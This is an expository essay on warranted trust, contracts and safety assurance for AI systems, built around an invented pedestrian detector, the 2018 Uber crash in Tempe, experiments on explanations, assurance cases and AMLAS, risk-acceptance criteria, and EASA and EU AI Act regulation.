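Trust in this sense is narrower than accepted dependence. The patient who thinks her ventilator is poor accepts her dependence on it but does not trust it, because she does not believe it will meet its contract.

Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. One can test this by imagining the system getting better or worse and asking whether the trust would change. For example, a well-funded developer may produce both an accurate model and an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, they would trust a less accurate model with the same interface just as much, so their trust is unwarranted, even if the actual model is excellent and never fails. The clinic that bought a machine without evidence also had unwarranted trust,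 even though it had no accidents.

Jacovi and colleagues divide the grounds for warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. Trust has intrinsic grounds when the user understands how the system actually reasons and finds that this matches good reasoning, as when a doctor supports a claim with respectable studies. Extrinsic grounds come from behaviour, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. For an AI system, they can be an expert's opinion, a record in use or results on a test set. Nobody can tell how a pedestrian detector reasons by reading its weights, so trust in it has to rest mostly on extrinsic grounds.

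Extrinsic grounds for trust are only as good as the evaluation, which only a system able to keep the contract should be able to pass. Suppose a contract allows one late detection in 10,000 encounters (the example car's figures are invented throughout). A safety driver who works 2,000 hours a year and has one encounter every ten hours sees 200 encounters a year.

| Actual rate of late detections | Chance that the driver sees none in a year | Chance of none in a test with 30,000 encounters |
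|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | Less than one in a trillion |

If the detector became ten times worse than the contract allows, the driver would probably still have a clean year. Trust based on that year would therefore hardly change, though trust based on the test would change a lot. Under a literal reading of the definition, the driver's trust still counts as warranted, because some change in the system could change it. Even the driver would notice a detector that missed half the people. Treating warrant as a matter of degree is more useful. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment that does this by measuring how much people's trust changes when the system is made better or worse.

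### One contract for the pedestrian detector

A contract for the example car's detector might apply on the mapped streets of its city, at up to 50 km/h, with a clean lens and nothing worse than light rain. Under those conditions, the detector must:

1. give the planner a list of people ten times a second;
2. include anyone in the car's path by the sixteenth image after the person comes into view 40 metres ahead, with at most one failure in 10,000 encounters;
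3. fail in at most one encounter in 1,000 with children, with wheelchair users and with people under umbrellas, counting each group separately;
4. cause at most one needless hard stop per 1,000 kilometres.

Without clause 4, a detector that reported people everywhere would keep the contract.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The detector loses a woman for five images, then finds her in time | Kept |
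| It misses one man in a month with 20,000 encounters, and the car hits him | No evidence of a breach |
| It misses one wheelchair user in five, and one encounter in 5,000 involves a wheelchair user | Clause 3 broken, clause 2 possibly kept |
| A list arrives half a second late | Clause 1 broken |
| It misses a child in a snowstorm | Not covered |

Clause 2 limits the failure rate. A detector exactly at the limit would fail twice in 20,000 encounters on average, and would fail six or more times less than 2 percent of the time. Six failures would therefore be strong evidence of a breach, but one failure would not, however serious its consequences. The same applies to a component whose answers vary between runs, because a single bad answer is compatible with an acceptable failure rate.

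The missed wheelchair users add only one failure in 25,000 encounters to the published overall rate. If a regulator sees only that rate, its trust in clause 2 may be warranted, but its trust in clause 3 is not, because the rate would barely change if the detector got worse at finding wheelchair users.

### From contract to assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby, following Schneier, distinguish two kinds of trust. We trust a friend to post a letter because we know the friend, and we trust the postal service to deliver it because rules and laws constrain it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the first kind is inappropriate for AI, although fluent chatbots encourage it. For the second kind, contractual trust, they treat the rules as contracts, a breach as a hazard, and the user's vulnerability as the harm a breach would cause. Showing that a system deserves contractual trust then means showing that harmful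 breaches will be rare enough. They argue that this is dependability assurance, which engineers already know, with the contract as the requirements.

The detector's contract translates easily into engineering terms. Clause 1 is a timing requirement, clause 2 limits the probability of failure on demand, and the opening conditions define an operational design domain. Engineers can apply their usual methods to these requirements, such as statistical testing or adding a guard so that a higher limit in clause 2 is acceptable.

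The argument reduces trustworthiness, but not trust, to dependability. A passenger may refuse to board a car with excellent assurance, or board one with none. Good assurance warrants a passenger's trust only if the passenger trusts the car because of that assurance, perhaps by relying on a regulator who has examined the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require stronger grounds for trust. Observed behaviour alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need, and an explanation helps only someone who can check it. A lay patient, for example, cannot verify an AI system's reasons for its medical advice. Jacovi and colleagues agree that even a simple, readable model gives lay users no intrinsic grounds for trust if they do not know what good reasoning in the field looks like. In practice, most people have to rely on experts, and their trust is warranted only if the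 experts would have judged a worse system differently.

### Contracts that nobody can write in full

Clause 3 lists only anticipated groups. A detector that always missed people carrying mattresses on their heads could satisfy all four clauses because such people are rare. Each miss would still be a failure, because failure depends on the system's function, not on its written specification. Meeting the contract is therefore equivalent to being dependable only to the extent that the clauses capture that function.

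Developers could add a clause to the contract that the detector must not miss any recognisable kind of person more than once in 1,000 encounters. Finding evidence for this clause, the most general in the contract, would be harder than stating it. Everyone would recognise a breach afterwards, but testers could not show in advance that the detector meets the clause, because the list of kinds has no end.

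A useful contract for a general-purpose language model is hard even to state, because the model's hazards depend on what people use it for and its developers do not know all the uses. Bloomfield and Rushby add that such a model will face more demands than any single application built on it, so it arguably needs stronger assurance, although strong assurance is harder to provide. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping the Trust Terrain* that trust is also harder to assess when the same prompt can produce different responses.

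One candidate for a general contract is the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, this was a list of a few dozen instructions, such as to choose the less harmful response without being preachy. Anthropic used such principles in training, so the model itself has to apply them. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead want a separate, assured guard to enforce them. But a guard cannot determine from a request to rewrite an essay whether the user is a student cheating or someone writing in a second language. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules can provide only weak assurance, though these rules may help developers add controls for particular applications.

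A contract for one application can be much firmer. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise records could require every allergy in the record's allergy field to appear in the summary. A short conventional program can check this each time, however the summary is worded. The contract would not cover an allergy that a doctor mentioned only in a free-text note, so staff need to know not to rely on the summary for those.

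### Matching trust to performance

People may trust a system too much or too little even when the contract is sound and the evidence is good. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, can lead to disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

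Two further measures describe how finely trust follows performance. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capabilities change. Specificity is how well the person distinguishes between the system's parts, functions or occasions of use when deciding how much to trust it. For example, a driver whose trust is specific watches the road more closely when it starts to rain.

Calibrated trust can be unwarranted, because a driver may have the right confidence in a detector by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) explains that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches the system, from justified trust, which rests on good indications. Someone who trusts a system because of convincing but forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well grounded. The deceived regulator's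 trust is of this kind. It is blameless but unwarranted, because the forged results would have looked the same for a worse detector.

People learn little about a system's failures from experience when those failures are rare. If the system detects late in one of 10,000 encounters, the safety driver would wait an average of 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, to see it happen. Until then, looking away has no consequences, so watching the road appears to achieve nothing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites research showing that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. Supervisors can therefore monitor a system less closely as it improves, a decline that researchers call automation complacency.

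### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph under computer control, with one operator in the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
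|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software reclassifies her several times, discarding her earlier positions each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
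| 0.02 | | Takes over the steering |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, and the remaining operator was the only protection left in an emergency like this one.

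The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. This operator was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

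Uber trusted its operators to keep their own contract, which was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Cameras in its cars could show whether they did, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's trust would hardly have changed if its operators had become less attentive, so it was largely unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test.

It is less clear what the operator believed about the car. She had recent evidence of its limits. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that it was handing back control, and she took over within three seconds. The NTSB considers her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she put the phone in place before the drive began, and people also break rules about phones in ordinary cars. We cannot tell from a single crash how much of her inattention came from failures being rare.

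When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. New cameras also sent an immediate alert whenever the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber could now base its trust in its operators on what they did.

### Experiments on driving and advice

Controlled studies can separate causes that act together in a crash, but rare failures are expensive to study. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with automated steering. Each driver completed eight trials of about 103 seconds. In every trial, the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. The less the drivers and the automation steered against each other, the more the drivers felt that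 the car understood their intentions.

The team had warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and failures occurred about every two minutes, so the experiment could not test complacency. The researchers call their results preliminary. A second simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), found that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

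Experiments on advice are easier because the AI can be wrong often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. The system combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Some in each group also received written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed.

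Participants followed the advice more often when they saw the two assessments agree, whether the advice was right or wrong. When they saw the assessments disagree, their decisions did not change. Across all cases, showing the assessments improved appropriate reliance (accepting good advice and overriding bad advice), but the improvement just missed statistical significance.

The participants' reaction was understandable, because outside the laboratory, agreement between two sources is often some evidence that they are right. The experiment had deliberately removed this connection. The result is still a warning for designers who want to display agreement between models. Separately trained models often share their mistakes, so such a display can make a shared error more persuasive.

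### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Explanations improved decisions in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, but mainly by making people follow the system's advice more often. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time without catching any errors. People can therefore score better without learning when to doubt the system.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy went from 49.8 percent to 48.8 percent. The experimenters had told them that the AI was about 76 percent accurate. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants relied on it too little and would have done much better by accepting every answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026)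 describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that among 301 participants, longer explanations raised confidence in a language model's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations can help when they reveal a specific conflict between the user's reasoning and the model's, according to other work that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on explanations and other aids. The aids improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to radiologists or trained safety drivers.

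A confidence score is more directly connected to performance, provided that high scores go with right answers. People appear to respond to the system's certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but the type of explanation did not affect their confidence. This response would help users of a well-calibrated model. It would mislead a driver who saw the pedestrian detector's scores, because the detector produces no score for a person it misses completely.

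### What questionnaires miss

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers do not show whether people rely on it appropriately. Part of the reason, according to Lee and See, is that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Operators who trust an automated system may have no time to switch it on, and overloaded operators may use one they distrust. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

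Observing behaviour is not enough either. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right. One developer accepts only the 90 right ones, while another accepts 80 of the right ones and all ten wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are identical, and they might give the same answers on a questionnaire. To tell them apart, somebody has to establish which suggestions were right.

For safety drivers, the equivalent is to record where they look and compare this with the moments when they had to intervene. If they have to intervene once in 100,000 hours, almost none of the recordings will include such a moment. Researchers can stage one in a simulator after several uneventful hours, but each driver provides only one useful observation, because drivers watch the automation more closely after seeing it fail.

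## Who accepts the risk, and on what evidence

A pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car depends on its detector without having agreed to, unlike a safety driver, who has at least agreed to sit in the car. The pedestrian usually does not know who trained the detector or how often it misses people. The company that releases the car and a regulator that permits it, or fails to stop it, accept this dependence on the pedestrian's behalf.

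The National Academies committee notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally gets involved early in developing an aircraft's safety systems, while the road-safety regulator NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. The FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, never software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge whether a program is safe without knowing where it will run. By the same reasoning, a regulator can approve a car with a particular detector for particular streets, but not the detector alone.

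In the traditional process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers first model the environment and state what the system must do. They look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that they deal with every hazard. Then they specify the design, build it and verify the result. Finally, they assemble an assurance case, an organised argument from evidence to the claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

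According to the same paper, verification failures have caused no modern aircraft accidents. The accidents came from incomplete requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A learned component makes verification a second weak point, because engineers do not understand the component well enough to verify it in the usual way.

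### A small assurance case

For the example car, whose figures are all invented, the main claim might be that it brakes too late in at most one encounter in a million. The claim covers the mapped streets of one city, speeds up to 50 km/h and nothing worse than light rain. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The detector finds people too late in at most one encounter in 10,000 | 30,000 representative encounters without a late detection |
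| B. The guard stops the car in at least 99 percent of the encounters where the detector is late | 300 staged encounters, all ending in a stop |
| C. The car slows down or pulls over when it leaves its permitted conditions | Checks against the map, and tests in fog and heavy rain |
| D. Every car has the software and hardware that the testers used | Comparison of installed files with the tested ones, and inspections |

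The argument connects these claims to the main one. If C and D are true, the car brakes too late only when the detector and the guard both fail, which happens with a probability of at most

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

The argument also has to account for doubt about each claim. If each of the four claims has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 percent. The conclusion of a case built from many claims can therefore be poorly supported even if each claim is fairly well supported.

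Now a reviewer asks who was in the 300 staged encounters, and learns that they all used standing, adult-sized dummies. The developers also have 200 recorded and simulated scenes in which the detector is late. In 20 of them, the person is lying or crouching so low that the guard's lidar registers an obstacle only in the last few metres. The guard would catch at most 180 of the 200, or 90 percent, and the calculation becomes

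10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵,

ten times the limit. All the evidence is still true, since the guard did stop for every dummy. The reviewer has defeated the step from that evidence to claim B, and the main claim falls with it. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater.

The developers could lower the car's speed, improve the guard or make a weaker claim. Suppose they improve the guard until it catches 98 percent of the known late detections. If future late detections resemble the known ones, the car will brake too late at most twice in a million encounters.

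### AMLAS

Claim A needs an argument of its own, because a reviewer will ask where the 30,000 encounters came from and what the developers did before the test. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building that argument. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for the pedestrian detector:

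1. Scope: engineers work out from the car's safety requirements what the detector must contribute, here a limit of one late detection in 10,000 encounters.
2. Requirements: they translate this limit into terms that apply to images, such as a box around every person by the sixteenth image, including in low sun and light rain.
3. Data: developers state what images they need and show that the collection is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for their own tests and for the final verification.
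4. Learning: they train the network, justify its design and test it on images it was not trained on.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test it on images that the developers have not used.
6. Deployment: engineers install it in the car, check that it still meets its requirements with the real camera and chip, and plan how to monitor it in use.

Each stage produces evidence and has a template for the matching part of the argument. If verification shows that the detector misses people under umbrellas, the developers go back to the data or the requirements and repeat the stages that follow.

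AMLAS is a template that makes it harder to forget a stage, but it cannot supply the complete specification that a pedestrian detector lacks. It is also hard to judge how strongly a given piece of evidence supports a claim of safety. For example, testers can measure what share of a network's neurons their test images activate, but no experience shows what share would show that a pedestrian detector is safe enough.

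### When the decision comes first

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. A team whose job is to show that a car is safe tends to collect evidence that it is, and the document may end up justifying a decision the company has already made.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that did not use machine learning, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case (an assurance case about safety), but the people responsible for it had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

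The usual reply is that a written argument gives outsiders something to criticise. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, value them as a way to invite wider challenge and want an explicit approach to bias in judgement. They aim for "indefeasible" assurance, in which no remaining doubt would change the decision. Burton and colleagues similarly call for openness about the strength of safety claims.

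Somebody who did not write the case should be paid to look for defeaters, and the case should record each doubt, how the developers answered it and who accepted any doubt that remained. The reviewer's question about dummies would then stay on record, and the next reviewer could ask whether the improved guard had been tested with people on the ground.

I think this reply succeeds only if a doubt can still stop the release. A company that has already announced a launch date may record every doubt faithfully and launch anyway, in which case the record would help an accident investigator but would not have protected anyone.

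### Three ways to say how safe is safe enough

Even a perfect assurance case shows only that a claim is true. Someone still has to decide whether braking late in two of every million encounters is acceptable, and the main criteria for deciding can lead to different conclusions.

The simplest rule for accepting risk is a fixed limit. Aviation uses one for its worst failures, which must be so unlikely that engineers don't expect any in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. If the limit for cars is braking late once in a million encounters, the example car fails.

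British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A company must adopt every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. This test normally applies only below an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. For example, the limit might be five late brakings in a million encounters.

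The third criterion is that the car should be safer than a human driver. If human drivers on the same streets brake too late ten times in a million encounters, the car is five times as safe.

To apply ALARP, suppose that the fleet has a million encounters a year and that half of the cases in which it brakes late cause a serious injury, so it seriously injures one person a year. An extra sensor would halve the number of injuries. If the sensor costs €10 million a year, preventing one injury costs €20 million. An authority that values preventing a serious injury at €500,000 would call this cost grossly disproportionate. If the price falls to €200,000 a year, preventing one injury costs only €400,000, and the company must fit the sensor.

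| Criterion | Sensor costs €10 million a year | Sensor costs €200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| At most one late braking in a million encounters | Reject | Reject |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept | Reject until the company fits the sensor |
| Safer than human drivers | Accept | Accept |

The car is the same in every cell, but under ALARP it becomes unacceptable because a supplier has lowered the price of a safety measure. This is an odd way to describe a car, but it is a sensible rule for companies because it makes them keep improving, while a fixed limit gives them no reason to go further once they have met it. The fixed limit is easier to check, but it forbids a car that would injure fewer people than the drivers it replaces.

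"Safer than human drivers" also leaves open which drivers are meant. A car may be safer than the average driver, when that average includes drunk and tired drivers, and still be less safe than a sober taxi driver. An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose the car brakes late twice in a million encounters, which makes it five times as safe as human drivers overall, but both cases involve wheelchair users, who account for only 200 of those encounters. The car then fails in one of every 100 encounters with wheelchair users. If human drivers fail equally often for everyone, they fail in one of every 100,000, so the car is a thousand times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are.

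No single criterion is adequate for someone who never agreed to the risk. A regulator could reasonably require a self-driving car to be safer than careful human drivers, both on average and for every group the regulator can identify, and then require the remaining risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### Aviation

Aviation has the most developed plan for approving learned components. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, the European aviation regulator EASA (2026) says that AI cannot lower safety expectations and that assurance effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output without that check. This is close to the idea of accepted dependence, since what matters is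 how much damage an error could do before anything else caught it.

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. The right-hand column applies its levels to cars.

| Level | In aviation | A comparable car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recorded images for engineers |
| 1 | Assists a person's analysis or decision | Warns the driver about a pedestrian |
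| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers and brakes while the driver supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Drives with nobody at the wheel |

FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's conference that month, is a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. According to the aviation journalist Ryan, its maker stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That would place the system at level 1.

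The technical core of EASA's approach is learning assurance. For conventional software, engineers break each requirement down into smaller ones until they reach the code. They cannot do this with a network's weights, so learning assurance covers the data and the training process instead. Applicants must show that their data are correct and representative of the stated operating conditions, and that the model performs well on new inputs and withstands disturbances. They verify the model after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The second check would catch a detector whose answers changed when it was converted to whole-number arithmetic.

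EASA has developed this guidance in concept papers. The first, in December 2021, covered level 1. The second, in March 2024, added level 2 and applied parts of the guidance to examples such as a camera-based landing aid and a Boeing project for automatic taxiing. EASA describes the objectives in the second paper as usable, but not as definitive or detailed guidance. Even so, according to its roadmap, EASA is already applying the papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the existing rules do not cover.

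EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's AI Act. It sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt these standards to particular parts of aviation. Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

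In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The comment period closed on 12 August. An aircraft that flew with as little supervision as a driverless car would therefore fall under the newest and least settled part of the framework.

Pilots have raised a more basic objection. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such applications because people cannot understand or track their processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every large neural network. EASA asks only for explanations that suit the safety and operational context, which is more workable but leaves applicants and regulators to argue over how much explanation is enough.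 EASA shares one of the pilots' worries, warning that simply placing a human "in the loop" does not make a system safe.

### Cars and shared standards

In the European Union, a regulator must approve new types of vehicle before they go on sale, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards.

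How well prior approval protects pedestrians depends on the tests. The National Academies committee cites as an example a United Nations regulation for automatic lane keeping that requires a vehicle to pass a standard set of scenarios, much like a driving test. A detector that always misses people under umbrellas would still pass if no scenario included umbrellas. But a company that certifies its own car could also leave umbrellas out of its tests, and no outsider would have a chance to notice before the car was on the road.

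Several technical standards could fill part of this gap:

| Document | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Requires a safety case for an autonomous product, but sets no pass mark for risk | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extends road-vehicle safety standards to AI, including its data and assurance argument | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes the properties and risks of AI in safety functions, in any industry | Published in early 2024 |
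| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Is meant to turn that description into requirements and validation methods | Still a draft in 2025 |

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 fit together reasonably well because the first calls for a safety argument about the whole vehicle and the second helps engineers with the part about learned components. Both are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a company can write a thorough safety case for a car that a regulator would reject.

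ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61508 for electronic systems and similar standards for machinery and industrial processes predate the widespread use of learned components. The committee expects TS 22440 to become a basis for revising them. It also found that general AI standards need to be made consistent with each industry's own, because a car maker gains little from following two incompatible sets of rules.

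### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the makers of high-risk AI systems duties such as managing risks, checking data, keeping records and providing for human oversight. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties in July 2026. The current dates are:

| AI system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
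| Safety components of products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2028 date applies to products in Section A of the Act's first annex. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. Taylor Wessing (2025) expected most AI that makes driving decisions to count as high-risk, but under the amended *Article 2*, only a few provisions apply directly to Section B products, and these exclude the main duties. Those duties will therefore not apply to the pedestrian detector under the Act itself on either date.

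The duties can still reach cars and aircraft through the laws of each industry. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's two proposals are the start of that work. The same amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

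Late standards were one reason for the postponement. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide that the Parliament updates.

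The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to systems intended by their maker to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not count. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, warn that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. An emergency brake seems to fall within the present definition, since its purpose is to prevent collisions. Systems that makers sell as conveniences but people come to depend on for safety are harder cases, because the definition depends only on the maker's intention.

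### Proof before wide use, and the cost of waiting

The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, instead of regulators relying on investigations after accidents. It compares this to medical research, where a review board examines an experiment on people before it starts and often again as it develops.

The committee wants people to have information about these systems, including what data developers used to train them, and does not urge broad public trust. A publicly funded, independent body would collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish safety analyses, as other bodies already do with crash tests. Experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that manufacturers could not design a system merely to pass them. Monitoring would continue after deployment, and manufacturers would have to remove the causes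 of incidents from cars already on the road.

Delaying a system until it is proven safe causes harm if the alternative is more dangerous. This is a practical concern, because Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though that finding comes from the company's own analysis. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the example car brakes too late less often than human drivers, who do so ten times in a million encounters. The car would have to complete 300,000 encounters without braking too late. A test fleet with 50,000 encounters a year would need six years to do that. If the car really brakes too late only twice in a million encounters, keeping the full fleet off the road for those six years would result in about 23 additional serious injuries.

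But nobody knows the car's true rate at the start. Let the regulator be 80 percent sure that it is two in a million and think that it is otherwise 40 in a million. The average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 in a million,

barely better than human drivers. Releasing the full fleet at once would be a gamble with a one in five chance of 15 extra serious injuries a year.

The test fleet has the same average risk per encounter, so it is no more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces, and it provides evidence about whether the car is the good one or the bad one. The good car has a 90 percent chance of a year without a late braking, and the bad one has a 14 percent chance. After such a year, the regulator can be about 96 percent sure that the car is the good one, and the average rate falls to about 3.4 in a million. The regulator could then allow a larger fleet after one year instead of six.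 Confidence would grow more slowly if there were more than two possible rates, and the whole calculation depends on sound reasons for the initial 80 percent confidence that the car is the good one.

Such a trial is compatible with the committee's demand for proof before *broad* use. The harm from delay is a good reason not to keep every car off the road until safety is nearly certain, but a poor reason to release a whole fleet on a company's assurance alone.

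A road trial would reveal little about safety for groups the cars rarely encounter. In 50,000 encounters, the test fleet would meet about ten wheelchair users. A car that fails for one wheelchair user in 100 would have a 90 percent chance of driving past all ten safely. The regulator should require several hundred staged encounters, with dummies in wheelchairs, before the first car goes on the road.
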